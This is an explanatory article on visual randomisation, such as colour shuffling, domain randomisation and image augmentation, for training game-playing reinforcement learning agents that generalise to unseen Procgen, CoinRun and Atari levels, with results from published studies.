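# Colour shuffling and visual randomisation for training game-playing agents that generalise to unseen levels

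## Game-playing agents and the test on unseen levels

Visual randomisation is a family of techniques for training agents, here meaning programs that play video games from the screen image. During training, the designer randomly changes the game's colours, backgrounds or textures but leaves the rules and the correct moves alone. Colour shuffling, one of these techniques, permutes colours by swapping the image's red, green and blue channels or by reassigning the entries of a fixed palette. The aim is to train an agent that copes with levels it never met in training, which ordinary agents often fail to do. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2019) observed in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* that an agent can master ten levels of a game and then fail badly on the eleventh.

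### Learning from the screen

Most of these agents learn by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a numerical score, without being told which actions were right. At each time step, the agent receives an observation, here a small colour image of the screen, and picks an action, such as a combination of buttons. The game then produces the next image and a reward, a number that is usually zero and becomes positive when something good happens, such as the agent picking up a coin. One run of play from start to finish is an episode, and the total reward over an episode is the return.

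The agent chooses actions using its policy, a function that takes the image and gives a probability for each available action. A neural network computes this function, and training adjusts the network's weights to increase the expected return. Most algorithms also train a value function, which predicts from the current image how much reward is still to come. The policy is commonly called the actor and the value function the critic, as in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe and colleagues, 2025). The actor and critic often share the layers that process the image.

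Most experiments on this subject use Proximal Policy Optimisation (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) describe as a loop in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. The current policy plays many copies of the game in parallel for a fixed number of steps. The algorithm then estimates each action's advantage by comparing what followed the action with what the value function had predicted. The advantage is positive if play went better than predicted and negative if it went worse. PPO makes actions with a positive advantage more probable in the situations where the agent took them, and actions with a negative advantage less probable. It updates the policy on the same batch of play several times before collecting a new one.

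Reusing a batch like this can push the policy too far, so PPO clips the update. Once an action's probability has moved by a set fraction, typically 20 per cent, from its value when the agent recorded the play, moving it further in the favoured direction no longer improves the training objective. On seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1, Schulman and colleagues measured an average of 0.82 with clipping and −0.39 with no restraint on the update. The value function also learns to predict returns more accurately, and many versions add a small bonus for randomness in the policy to keep the agent exploring.

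The training loop uses only images, actions and rewards. It has no labels to distinguish a spike that is part of the game from the decorative sky behind it, so an agent can learn to base its actions on either.

### A game as a distribution over levels

An agent that trains and plays on one level can score well by memorising a sequence of moves. To find out whether it has learned the game, researchers need many levels, which they can create with procedural generation. A program builds each level from a number called the seed, and the same seed always gives the same level.

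A game can be treated as a probability distribution over levels, with one level drawn at the start of each episode. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) formalises this as a contextual Markov decision process, which is an ordinary sequential decision problem with one extra variable, the context, that is drawn at the start of an episode and stays fixed until the end. In a procedurally generated game, the context is the seed. The context can affect where things start, how they move, what earns reward, and how the underlying state is turned into an image, but the set of actions is the same in every context.

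The test follows from this picture. The experimenter trains the agent on a fixed set of seeds, freezes the network, and lets it play held-out levels, which come from other seeds. The agent gets no practice there and no further learning, which is why the literature speaks of "zero-shot" generalisation. If $R(\pi, C)$ stands for the expected return of policy $\pi$ averaged over the levels in a set $C$, the generalisation gap is

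$$\text{gap}(\pi) = R(\pi, C_{\text{train}}) - R(\pi, C_{\text{test}})$$

A small gap between training and held-out scores does not by itself show that an agent plays unseen levels well. A policy that presses buttons at random has a gap of roughly zero, and a training method can shrink the gap by making the agent worse on the training levels. Kirk and colleagues therefore recommend judging agents first by their held-out score and using the gap as a supplement.

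### CoinRun and Procgen

Much of the evidence comes from two OpenAI benchmarks. CoinRun, which Cobbe and colleagues built for their 2019 study, is a simple platform game. The character starts at the far left, and a single coin lies at the far right, beyond fixed and moving obstacles that kill the character on contact. The coin is the only reward. An episode ends when the character collects the coin or dies, or after 1,000 steps. A very good player needs between 50 and 500 steps. The generator draws a difficulty from 1 to 3 for each level, which influences the number and size of the sections and how often obstacles appear. The agent receives a 64 by 64 pixel image with three colour channels, centred on the character. Because a single image does not show how fast the character is moving, the designers painted two small squares in the upper left corner to encode its horizontal and vertical velocity.

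A few months later, *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) introduced Procgen, a set of 16 procedurally generated games that all use 64 by 64 colour images and the same 15 actions. They include a revised CoinRun; Heist, a maze in which the player needs coloured keys for coloured locks; Chaser, which is similar to Pac-Man; and Miner, in which a robot digs for diamonds under falling boulders. According to the *Procgen Benchmark* documentation, the revised CoinRun no longer paints the velocity into the image and is much harder as a result, so scores from the two versions are not comparable.

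Each game has two difficulty settings. The recommended protocol for the hard setting is 500 training levels and 200 million steps of play. For the easy setting, which needs about an eighth of the computing power, it is 200 levels and 25 million steps. Testing uses the full distribution of levels, which has so many possible seeds that the agent will hardly ever see a training level again. Researchers still use the easy protocol. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026), for example, trains on seeds 0 to 199 and tests on an unlimited stream from seed 200 upwards.

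### How many levels an agent needs

The clearest measurement of the problem comes from the original CoinRun. Cobbe and colleagues trained agents with PPO on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, plus one agent on an unbounded supply in which practically every episode brought a new level (about 2 million in all). Every agent got the same 256 million steps, so a larger set meant fewer visits to each level. The researchers repeated the whole experiment five times with fresh training sets, and averaged each final score over 10,000 episodes. They also ran it with two image-processing networks, a small three-layer one familiar from earlier work on Atari games and a deeper one known as IMPALA. A selection of the results, as the percentage of levels solved:

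| Training levels | Small network: training | Small network: held-out | IMPALA: training | IMPALA: held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 8,000 | 88.9 | 84.0 | 98.1 | 97.3 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unbounded | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

With the small network, Cobbe and colleagues saw substantial overfitting below 4,000 training levels and some even at 16,000. At 4,000, the gap between training and test scores is still almost 12 points. The small network's training score also falls from 99.5 to about 89 as the set grows, presumably because it can memorise a hundred levels but not thousands. IMPALA does no better than the small network when trained on 100 levels, but it benefits far more from a larger set, and its gap is under 2 points by 4,000 levels. The number of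 levels an agent needs therefore depends heavily on the network, and a figure from one architecture does not carry over to another.

Other games show the same overfitting as CoinRun. For Procgen, Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels and found strong overfitting to small sets in almost every game. Closing the gap between training and test performance took as many as 10,000 levels. They also trained agents on one fixed sequence of levels, roughly the way Atari games work. In most games, these agents became competent on the first several levels, but testing them with the levels in random order showed that they had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

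The standard sets of 200 and 500 levels are therefore deliberately small enough for agents to overfit. Researchers cannot add more levels, so they have to get agents to generalise better from the ones they have. Visual randomisation is one way to try. In an early example from the CoinRun study, covering patches of the image with randomly coloured rectangles raised the score on held-out levels.

### Reading a held-out score

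Cobbe and colleagues set the bottom of the Procgen scale by training policies with the image masked out. On CoinRun these policies scored 5 out of a possible 10, which means they reached the coin on about half the levels. That figure is for the revised game, not the one in the table. Still, it suggests that the agents trained on 100 levels, which scored 67 per cent on unseen levels, had learned rather little that they could use elsewhere.

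Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, makes a related point by comparing agents with uniformly random play on the same levels. In Heist, which gives a reward of 10 for the gem and nothing otherwise, PPO agents trained for 25 million steps averaged 6.94 on their training levels, where random play scores 3.54. On held-out levels they averaged 3.00, and random play scores 3.15. The agents had a generalisation gap of nearly 4 points, but their training gave them no measurable advantage over random play on new levels.

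Test scores also depend on how the agent picks its actions. It can sample from the policy's probabilities, as it does in training, or always take the most probable action. On held-out levels of Miner, Keshari got 5.93 by sampling and 0.60 by always taking the most probable action with the same networks, compared with 1.17 for random play. These were short runs of 8 million steps, which leave policies that spread probability more evenly across actions than full training would. Of the twelve published Procgen codebases that Keshari audited, eleven test on held-out levels, and all eleven sample when testing PPO-type agents. This difference therefore probably doesn't affect comparisons between published methods, but it may affect comparisons between a published score and someone's own evaluation.

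### New graphics, new layouts, or both

"Unseen level" covers three different situations:

- **New graphics on a known layout.** The platforms, walls and enemies are where they were in training, but the background or the sprites are new.
- **A new layout in known graphics.** The agent has met all the artwork before, and the arrangement is new.
- **New graphics and a new layout.** Neither is familiar.

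An agent can pass one of these tests and fail another. Ko and Ok (2022), in *Efficient Scheduling of Data Augmentation for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, modified Procgen to test backgrounds and layouts separately. They trained agents on 200 levels with a single background, then tested them on the same levels with new backgrounds and on new level layouts with the original background. In Chaser, plain PPO scored 5.63 in training and 4.83 on new layouts, a modest loss. On new backgrounds it scored 0.87, not far above the 0.5 reported in the Procgen paper for a policy with no image. In Heist, new layouts lowered the score more than new backgrounds did. PPO scored 9.2 in training, 5.18 on new backgrounds and 4.13 on new layouts, and the last score is not much better than random play.

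Training with one background is an extreme case, since the agent has no chance to learn that backgrounds vary. They do vary in ordinary Procgen, so much of the later evidence depends on whether the standard test shows the agent any new artwork.

The test on unseen levels mostly does not test agents on unfamiliar artwork. According to Cobbe and colleagues, the seed in every Procgen game determines the backgrounds and other artwork as well as the layout, though some games have a more varied pool of artwork than others. Training and test levels come from the same generator, so they draw on the same pool. The US Army Research Lab gives this as a reason for its *Procgen OOD Benchmark*, an extension of the suite, noting that standard test levels are drawn independently from the same distribution as the training levels.

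The share of the pool that an agent sees in training depends on the pool's size. If a game had 20 equally likely backgrounds, the chance that a given one never appeared in 200 training levels would be $0.95^{200}$, or about 1 in 30,000. With 100 backgrounds, the chance would be $0.99^{200}$, or about 13 per cent, and test levels would occasionally show a new one. A held-out level can also pair a familiar background with familiar enemies that never appeared in front of it in training. The standard Procgen test is therefore mainly a test of new layouts in known graphics, and a good score on it is weak evidence that an agent would still play well if the artwork changed.

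One seed sets everything at once, so it is also hard to tell from a standard score what an agent has got better at. *Temporal Disentanglement of Representations for Improved Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) set out to measure how well its network separated the factors that vary between levels, but could not hold those factors fixed in Procgen. The extension from the US Army Research Lab adds these controls. An experimenter can withhold, say, half of the backgrounds during training, or some of the player or enemy sprites, and then test on the full range. The extension covers 14 of the 16 games. One of the two it leaves out is Chaser, where Ko and Ok's agent lost most of its score when given a new background.

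## How an agent comes to depend on appearance

Ko and Ok's Chaser agent earned every reward in front of the same background, so training never penalised it for relying on that background. Agents generally come to depend on appearance in this way, by earning reward on a limited set of levels and learning to respond partly to how those levels look.

The learning rule makes dependence on appearance hard to avoid. When PPO makes a successful action more probable, it does so for all images like the one on the screen. In the simplest policy network, each action's score is the sum of every pixel's brightness times a weight. The update to each weight is proportional to its pixel's brightness, whether the pixel belongs to a spike or a cloud. Over many varied levels, clouds appear about as often before good jumps as before bad ones, so their updates roughly cancel. The updates don't cancel when there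 are only a few levels, because the same cloud hangs over the same spike every time.

### The part that carries the state and the part that varies with the level

Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, gave the problem its name and a simple model. In the model, all levels share one underlying game, and only the way the game turns into an image differs. If $s$ is the state of the game (where the character, monsters and items are) and $\theta$ is the level's parameter, the agent observes

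$$\phi_\theta(s) = h\big(f(s),\, g_\theta(s)\big)$$

The function $f$ produces the features that mean the same thing on every level. The function $g_\theta$ produces the features that change with the level and don't help with playing a new one, such as background and textures, and $h$ combines the two into the observation. Observational overfitting means fitting the policy to $g_\theta$. A policy is invariant to $g_\theta$ if its action probabilities don't depend on $\theta$. In this model, such a policy earns the same reward on every level and has no generalisation gap, and visual randomisation is an attempt to train one. Colour can belong to $f$ instead of $g_\theta$, as in Heist, where the colour of a key determines which lock it opens.

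A linear example from the same paper shows why reward alone does not pick out the right part. Suppose the best action is a fixed function of the state, $a = Ps$. The agent receives two blocks of numbers: $W_c s$, with the same matrix on every level, and $W_\theta s$, with a new random matrix for each level. Each block contains the whole state, and multiplying by the transposed matrix recovers it. On a single training level, the policy

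$$a = \alpha\, P W_c^\top (W_c s) + (1-\alpha)\, P W_\theta^\top (W_\theta s)$$

gives the best action for any value of $\alpha$. On a second level $\theta'$, the last term becomes $(1-\alpha)\,P W_\theta^\top W_{\theta'} s$, which is wrong unless $\alpha = 1$. The training level rewards all these policies equally.

For a one-step version of this problem, Song and colleagues proved that gradient descent, the usual way of adjusting weights, cannot remove the unwanted term, so some overfitting is certain. In simulations that used 100 useful numbers and 1,000 level-specific ones by default, the gap grew roughly with the square root of the number of level-specific ones. Game images probably have a similar imbalance, since a 64 by 64 colour image has 12,288 values and the positions that matter would fit in a few dozen. Adding linear layers narrowed the gap, even though it doesn't let a linear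 policy compute anything new. The choice of network therefore affects how much an agent overfits, as it did in CoinRun.

Experiments with *Sonic the Hedgehog* prompted the model. The agents trained on 47 levels and earned reward for moving to the right. Saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most influence a network's output, picked out the timer in the corner of the screen, along with clouds and background textures. In a side-scrolling game, these all change as the character advances, so they indicate how far the character is through the level.

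Two experiments support this reading of the saliency maps, which are easy to over-interpret. An agent that saw only the scoreboard reached a training reward of 5,000, the point at which Song and colleagues stopped training the ordinary agents. Hiding the scoreboard behind a black rectangle during training raised the average reward on 11 unseen levels from 1,052 to 1,141 with a small network and from 1,130 to 1,250 with IMPALA. The standard deviation between runs was 40, so the improvement is probably real, though modest.

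### Bright dogs and dark cats

An experimenter who completely controls a surface cue can more easily test whether a network relies on it. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2019) ran such a test with photographs in *Network Randomization*. They trained ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, on bright dogs and dark cats, then tested it on dark dogs and bright cats. The animal's shape and brightness both predicted the right answer in training, but only shape did in the test. The classifier scored 95.0 per cent on the training pictures and 40.3 per cent on the test pictures, where random guessing would score 50 per cent.

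Lee and colleagues then repeated the training with various alterations to the pictures, averaging each result over three runs:

| Alteration during training | Accuracy on reversed brightness (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 40.3 |
| Masking patches of the image | 41.2 |
| Colour jitter (brightness, contrast, saturation) | 43.5 |
| Inverting the colours | 47.1 |
| Greyscale | 70.9 |
| Random convolution | 84.4 |

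Random convolution, which passes the image through a small filter with newly drawn random weights, did best by a wide margin. Colour jitter hardly helped, probably because a bright dog is still brighter than most dark cats after a small change in brightness. An alteration has to be strong enough to break the link between the cue and the answer. The greyscale result is harder to explain, since converting an image to grey keeps the difference in brightness. Presumably the plain classifier had also been using hue.

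The test is harsher than anything an agent normally meets because it pairs each familiar background with the opposite of the right move, whereas the backgrounds in new levels are merely unfamiliar. The 40.3 per cent is therefore good evidence that a network will use an easy cue when one is available, but it is a poor guide to how much performance an agent would lose on a new level.

### Atari agents on recoloured games

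Atari games have fixed artwork, so training an agent on one of them is like training the linear policy on a single level. An early demonstration used Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. In *Transfer Learning for Related Reinforcement Learning Tasks via Image-to-Image Translation*, Gamrian and Goldberg (2018) made purely visual changes to the screen, such as adding green lines or a rectangle, and a trained agent then scored 3 points or fewer. They also trained a second network to redraw the altered frames in the original style. This network sometimes added or removed bricks by mistake, but the old agent played perfectly on the redrawn frames, which shows that it could still play Breakout when the screen looked as it had in training.

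Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) ran a larger set of tests in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*. Their tool, HackAtari, overwrites values in a game's memory to change its colours or simplify its rules. The agents trained on 200 million frames of the original games, then played the altered ones with no further learning. The table gives scores for PPO and IMPALA on the variants that change only colours. IMPALA here means the training algorithm, not the deeper CoinRun network named after it.

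| Game and change | PPO: original | PPO: altered | IMPALA: original | IMPALA: altered | Random play: altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing, player red | 99 | −1 | 94 | −3 | 1 |
| Breakout, paddle and ball red | 391 | 4 | 303 | 76 | 1 |
| Breakout, all bricks red | 391 | 413 | 303 | 247 | 1 |
| Freeway, all cars black | 31 | 25 | 33 | 28 | 0 |
| River Raid, new colour scheme | 16,186 | 368 | 17,421 | 721 | 1,476 |

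The damage depends heavily on which object changes colour. PPO played Breakout as well as before when the bricks were red, but could barely play when the paddle and ball, the two objects it has to track, were red. In River Raid both agents did worse than random play. The PPO agents received greyscale images, so the recoloured objects only looked lighter or darker to them. Converting the screen to greyscale evidently does not protect an agent from colour changes.

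Blüml and colleagues compared the agents with 128 people, each of whom played one game and one variation of it. People's average score rose from 8.4 to 10.3 in Breakout when the paddle and ball were red, and from −2.8 to −0.9 in Boxing when the player was red. Everyone played the altered version last, after at least 25 minutes of practice, which may have helped them. The Boxing players were also no better than random play to begin with, so their scores had little room to fall. The Breakout comparison is still informative, because those players were well above random play and their average score did not fall when the colours changed.

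The weakness persists in more recent tests. *JAXtari* (Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt Atari games so that researchers can edit the sprites and rules directly, and trained PPO agents on 15 unmodified games. Swapping sprites without changing the gameplay made the agents fail on several of them.

This dependence is hard to detect from an agent's score on the original game. Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained Breakout agents with four algorithms: PPO, its relative A2C, DQN and QR-DQN. The last two learn to predict the return of each action and train on a store of past play. Saliency maps were used to track how much each object influenced the network. Early in training, all the agents shifted their attention from the bricks and score display to the ball and paddle before their scores improved.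 Later, the DQN and QR-DQN agents shifted back until the bricks accounted for about 60 per cent of total attention, compared with about 20 per cent for PPO and A2C.

On the ordinary game, QR-DQN scored about as well as PPO. Recolouring the bricks made the DQN and QR-DQN agents lose nearly all their score but did not lower the scores of PPO and A2C. Recolouring the score display and the wall did not lower any of the four agents' scores.

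DQN may not always depend on brick colour. The DQN agents that Blüml and colleagues tested scored 123 on ordinary Breakout and 144 with all the bricks red. The two studies used different training settings and may have used different colours. Their PPO results are consistent.

### When the look identifies the level

An agent that trains on many levels sees more variety than this, but if every level has its own look, the agent can still use appearance to recognise which level it is on and learn the right moves for each.

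CoinRun has enough artwork to make this possible. According to Lee and colleagues, the game draws each level's style from 34 backgrounds, 6 kinds of ground, 5 characters and 9 moving obstacles, which makes $34 \times 6 \times 5 \times 9 = 9{,}180$ combinations. If the draws are uniform and independent, any two levels have a 1 in 9,180 chance of matching. A training set of 500 levels contains $500 \times 499 / 2 = 124{,}750$ pairs, so about 14 pairs would match, and roughly 95 per cent of the levels would have a unique combination. On average, about 15 levels would share each background, and two or three would share both background and ground.

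These associations do not help on a held-out level, where the combination of artwork is usually new. In about 5 per cent of cases it matches a training level, but the layout is different, so the remembered moves are wrong.

An agent can memorise a level that looks unique, but it won't necessarily do so. By the same calculation, about 65 per cent of levels in a set of 4,000 still look unique, yet IMPALA's gap in the original CoinRun was under 2 points at that size. With thousands of levels to remember and fewer visits to each, a general rule is probably easier to learn than a list of special cases.

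Memorising can also earn more reward in training than playing properly. Bertran, Phielipp and colleagues (2020), in *Instance-based Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, treat each training level as an "instance", a fixed function from sequences of actions to what the agent sees and earns, so repeating the same actions on it gives exactly the same result. They compare memorising to speed-running, in which a player who knows a level by heart moves at full speed because they already know what hazards lie beyond the edge of the screen. Someone playing the level for the first time has to be more careful and finishes more slowly.

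Their result can be written with the average return $R(\pi, C)$. Let $\pi_I$ be the best policy for the training levels when it may use any clue to which level it is on. Let $\pi_S$ be the best policy for the game as a whole that uses only what the agent can infer about the current state. Then

$$R(\pi_I, C_{\text{train}}) \ge R(\pi_S, C_{\text{train}}) \quad\text{and}\quad R(\pi_S, C_{\text{all}}) \ge R(\pi_I, C_{\text{all}})$$

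where $C_{\text{all}}$ is the full distribution of levels. The policy that the designer wants can therefore score lower in training than the one that memorises, and an algorithm that maximises training reward will favour the wrong one. Bertran and colleagues also show that as the number of independent levels grows, what happens on the training set becomes indistinguishable from the general rules of the game, which removes the advantage of memorising.

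### Layouts identify levels too

The same argument applies when the clue is a level's layout rather than its visual decoration. Bertran and colleagues give two ways to recognise a CoinRun level, by its background theme and by its layout. For example, a level might be the only one in the training set with two enemies before the first platform. Thirteen independent yes-or-no facts about the layout, such as whether there is a gap or a spike at a particular spot, are enough to distinguish $2^{13} = 8{,}192$ arrangements, nearly as many as the artwork does.

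Random recolouring stops an agent from recognising levels by their colours, but not by their layout. An agent trained this way may cope with any background and still have memorised its levels by their platforms. The designer can't scramble the layout too, because the agent needs to see it to play. Memory raises the same difficulty, because an agent often needs several past images to work out what is going on, and those images also help it identify the level. Bertran and colleagues therefore changed the training procedure instead of the images. They trained several policies on different subsets of levels and used a consensus of those policies to collect new play, so that the agent is less likely to learn tricks that work on only one level.

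In their Atari tests, Blüml and colleagues included PPO agents that received binary masks of the objects instead of the ordinary image, which removed colour as a clue. The new colour scheme in River Raid barely changed these agents' score, from 7,958 to 7,850, and making the player red in Boxing had no effect. But in Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, the same kind of agent fell from 33 points to 0 when the cars stopped moving, even though this makes crossing trivial and people scored twice as much as before. Stopping the cars changes the game's behaviour, not its layout, but the result shows that an agent can be unaffected by colour changes and still depend on other regularities of its training games.

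Evidence about layouts is harder to interpret. Ko and Ok's Heist agent did worse on new mazes than on new backgrounds, but a new maze also requires navigation that the agent may never have learned. *Where It Breaks* (2026) describes a Pac-Man agent, built on a model that handles both images and text, whose performance on its training seeds did not carry over to held-out ones. Shortcuts tied to particular layouts could explain this, but so could the model's poor transcription of what was on the screen.

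In *Bootstrap State Representation using Style Transfer for Better Generalization*, Rahman and Xue train agents on frames redrawn in the style of other frames from the same game. They expect the method to work well in games whose levels differ in colour and texture, and less well where the levels differ in structure, as mazes do.

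## Domain randomisation: changing the game's own graphics

In ordinary CoinRun, one seed fixes both a level's platforms and its artwork. With domain randomisation, the game instead picks new graphics at random whenever a level starts, so the agent can see the same platforms in front of a desert in one episode and a nebula in the next. The term covers random changes to any of a simulator's settings, including friction and weight, but here it refers only to changes in appearance.

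### Origins in robotics

Robot designers tried this because training a real robot by trial and error is slow and breaks things, and simulated images never look quite like camera images. Sadeghi and Levine (2016), in *CAD2RL*, trained a drone to fly along corridors without using any real photographs. They built 3D hallways by hand and rendered them with randomly chosen wall textures, lights and furniture. The images were far from realistic, but the trained network flew real drones through two university buildings, with 6 collisions in 164 metres in one and 4 in 55 metres in the other.

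Those flights don't isolate the effect of the random graphics, so Sadeghi and Levine separately tested how well networks could mark obstacle-free areas in 620 images of real corridors. A network trained on nine hallways with random textures and lighting beat one trained on the same hallways with fixed textures and lighting. It also beat a network trained on a realistic 3D scan of one of the test buildings, but the scan covered only one hallway, so that difference may not be due to the graphics alone.

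*Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks* (Tobin, Fong and colleagues, 2017) used much cruder graphics. Its network had to locate an object on a table from one camera image. Every surface in a training image got a flat random colour, a gradient or a checker pattern, and the lights, camera position and up to ten distracting objects also varied. The aim was to provide enough variety that reality would look like "just another variation" to the network. On real webcam images the average error was about 1.5 cm, and a robot using the network's estimates picked up the right object in 38 of 40 attempts.

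Two of their further experiments show how much accuracy depends on the variety chosen for training. With 10,000 training images, accuracy dropped markedly when the images used fewer than 1,000 different textures. A network trained with random textures but no distracting objects was off by 7.2 cm when such objects appeared, compared with 1.8 cm for the full method.

### The objective, and when it transfers

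Let $\xi$ stand for the rendering settings, $p$ for the distribution from which the game draws them, and $R(\pi,\xi)$ for the expected return of policy $\pi$ under those settings. Training with domain randomisation maximises

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim p}\big[R(\pi, \xi)\big]$$

The average over $\xi$ is the key difference from the standard objective, according to *Distilled Domain Randomization* (2021). PPO needs no modification. Each parallel copy of the game draws its own settings, and the average over many episodes approximates the expectation.

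*Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2021) gives a short argument that limits how badly a policy that maximises this average can do in any single version of the game. Suppose the game has $M$ equally likely versions, and some policy falls short of the best possible return by at most $C$ in each. The policy that maximises $J$ then also has an average shortfall of at most $C$, so its shortfalls add up to at most $MC$. None can be negative, so its shortfall in any single version is at most $MC$.

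Chen and colleagues were considering variation in physics, where the best actions differ between versions and $C$ is above zero. If only the graphics vary, the same moves are right in every version, so a policy that ignores those differences can have $C = 0$. Any policy that maximises $J$ then plays perfectly in every version the game might sample.

Domain randomisation works only if the visual changes don't affect the rules or rewards. In *Intervention Design for Effective Sim2Real Transfer*, Mozifian, Zhang and colleagues (2020) express this condition with bisimulation, under which two states are equivalent if every action earns the same reward in both and leads to equivalent next states. Their example of a bad change is recolouring the goal when the robot's task is to reach a red goal. *Unsupervised Feature Learning for Manipulation with Contrastive Domain Randomization* (2021) gives a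 similar condition for supervised learning, that the correct label must not depend on the factor being randomised.

The argument also covers only versions that the game can draw. For graphics outside that set, the policy has to react smoothly to changes in appearance. Slaoui, Clements and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Visual Domain Randomization for Reinforcement Learning*, measure this with a constant $K$, the largest change in the policy's action probabilities per unit of change in the image when one rendering of a state replaces another. If $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$ are the expected returns under renderings $\phi_1$ and $\phi_2$, then

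$$|\eta_1 - \eta_2| \le \frac{2\, r_{\max} K}{(1-\gamma)^2}\, \lVert \phi_1 - \phi_2 \rVert_\infty$$

Here $r_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward, $\gamma$ is the discount factor, which reduces a reward's value for each step of delay, and the last term is the largest difference between the two images of any state. The bound is a weak guarantee because returns can never differ by more than $2r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$ anyway. With $\gamma = 0.999$, the value that Lee and colleagues used for CoinRun, the bound is tighter than this limit only when $K\lVert \phi_1 - \phi_2 \rVert_\infty$ is below 0.001, meaning that new graphics may shift the action probabilities by at most a tenth of a percentage point. The inequality is therefore more useful as a reason to aim for a small $K$ than as a way to predict held-out scores.

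The theory for randomising physics needs more assumptions. Chen and colleagues stress that the policy needs memory to work out which version it is in, whereas a policy facing only new graphics doesn't need to know. *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (2025) criticises their bound for growing with roughly the cube of the number of simulators, and instead fits the distribution of settings to data recorded from the target. According to *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies* (2026), the known bounds also assume a finite set of actions. Many robots don't have one, but Procgen does, with 15 actions, so this restriction matters less for games.

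Training may still fail to find the policy that maximises $J$, and the policy it finds may still depend on the graphics. A large enough network could learn a separate way of playing for each colour scheme and score just as well in training. Slaoui and colleagues saw signs of this in CartPole, a simple task of balancing a pole on a moving cart. Their agent, trained with random background colours, earned very different returns on different colours, and its network represented the same situation differently depending on the background.

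### Redrawing a game step by step

A designer starts by separating what the player needs to see from what is decoration, and then chooses which settings to draw at random:

| Setting | What varies | What has to survive |
|---|---|---|
| Palette | Colours of surfaces and objects | Colour matches that matter, such as key and lock |
| Tiles | Artwork for floors and walls | Where each tile is and whether it is solid |
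| Sprites | Artwork for the player, enemies and items | Collision shapes, and a visible difference between an enemy and a prize |
| Background | The picture behind the level | Enough contrast to see the objects |
| Lighting (3D games) | Number, colour and position of lights | Enough light to see by |

A recent game-playing agent, *Player-1* (2026), trains on games randomised in this way. The appearance settings preserve collision geometry and each object's function, and linked parts of an object get compatible colours. The random values cluster around the game's original ones, so familiar-looking versions are the most common. Layouts and starting positions belong to a separate group of settings, so the graphics can vary without changing the difficulty.

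Another choice is when to draw new random settings. *Player-1* draws them at the start of each episode and keeps them until the end, which is the usual practice. Tobin and colleagues drew new settings for every image, but their images were unrelated stills. Doing this for every frame of a game would make the screen flicker, and an agent that judges speed by comparing successive frames would have to separate movement from colour changes. Some robotics work does change settings within an episode. *FAVR* (2026) describes a test in which the lighting can vary from one render to the next, though this variation has only a 2 per cent chance of being switched on.

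Choosing new graphics at random once per episode still gives plenty of variety. If episodes last 250 steps on average, the 25 million steps of Procgen's easy protocol contain 100,000 episodes, or 500 visits to each of the 200 training levels, and every visit could have new graphics. The game needs separate random seeds for the layout and the artwork. With CoinRun's 9,180 combinations of artwork, 500 levels would give about 4.6 million pairings of layout and artwork, compared with 500 in the ordinary game. The agent can still memorise the layouts, because there are still only 500 of them.

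All this requires access to the game, because the designer has to edit its code, replace its artwork files or, as Blüml and colleagues did with Atari games, overwrite values in its memory while it runs. Lee and colleagues say they altered the image instead because changing the game requires such access.

### Altering the finished image instead

Image augmentation changes the picture after the game has drawn it, so it works with any game that produces a picture. Mozifian and colleagues call this a post-rendering intervention, in contrast to a rendering intervention, which changes how the simulator draws the scene. But a finished image is only a grid of colour values and doesn't record which pixels are coin and which are wall. A simple augmentation can recolour the whole screen or a random patch of it, but it can't recolour every wall and leave the coin alone. The game engine can recolour only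 the walls because it draws them separately from the coin.

An experiment with ViZDoom, a research version of the shooting game *Doom*, suggests that information from the game engine can help agents cope with changed graphics. In *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning in 3D Environments through Semantic Segmentation* (2025), changing only the wall textures on a familiar map cut an image-based agent's average number of kills by 11 per cent. The drop was 1 per cent for an agent that also received the engine's labels for what each pixel showed, and 5 per cent when a second network had to estimate those labels from the image. This was a small side experiment, and more textures need to be tested before drawing firm conclusions, according to the paper.

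With either method, the designer has to guess which changes will matter. In *Normalization Enhances Generalization in Visual Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Lyu and colleagues (2024) trained agents in a driving simulator under one kind of weather and tested them under others. After training in heavy rain with random convolution, an agent averaged a return of 53 on a wet road at noon. An agent that normalised its internal features instead averaged 173. The weather may also have changed how the car handled, so graphics may not account for the whole difference.

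### Sixteen mazes against random filters

Lee and colleagues compared the two approaches in DeepMind Lab, a first-person 3D game. The agent explores a small maze for 90 seconds and earns ten points each time it reaches a goal object, which then moves. One PPO agent trained with a single style of walls and floors. Another trained in 16 versions of the maze, made by combining four wall styles with four floor styles. A third trained in one version, with random convolution applied to its images. The test used the same maze layout with 36 combinations of unseen walls and floors. Lee and colleagues ran a similar comparison with a simulated robot that lifts blocks, using 25 combinations of table and block colours.

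| Training | DeepMind Lab score | Block-lifting score |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, one environment | 55.4 ± 33.2 | 59.2 ± 31.9 |
| PPO, 16 or 25 randomised environments | 218.3 ± 99.2 | 168.8 ± 155.8 |
| PPO with random convolution, one environment | 358.2 ± 81.5 | 356.8 ± 15.4 |
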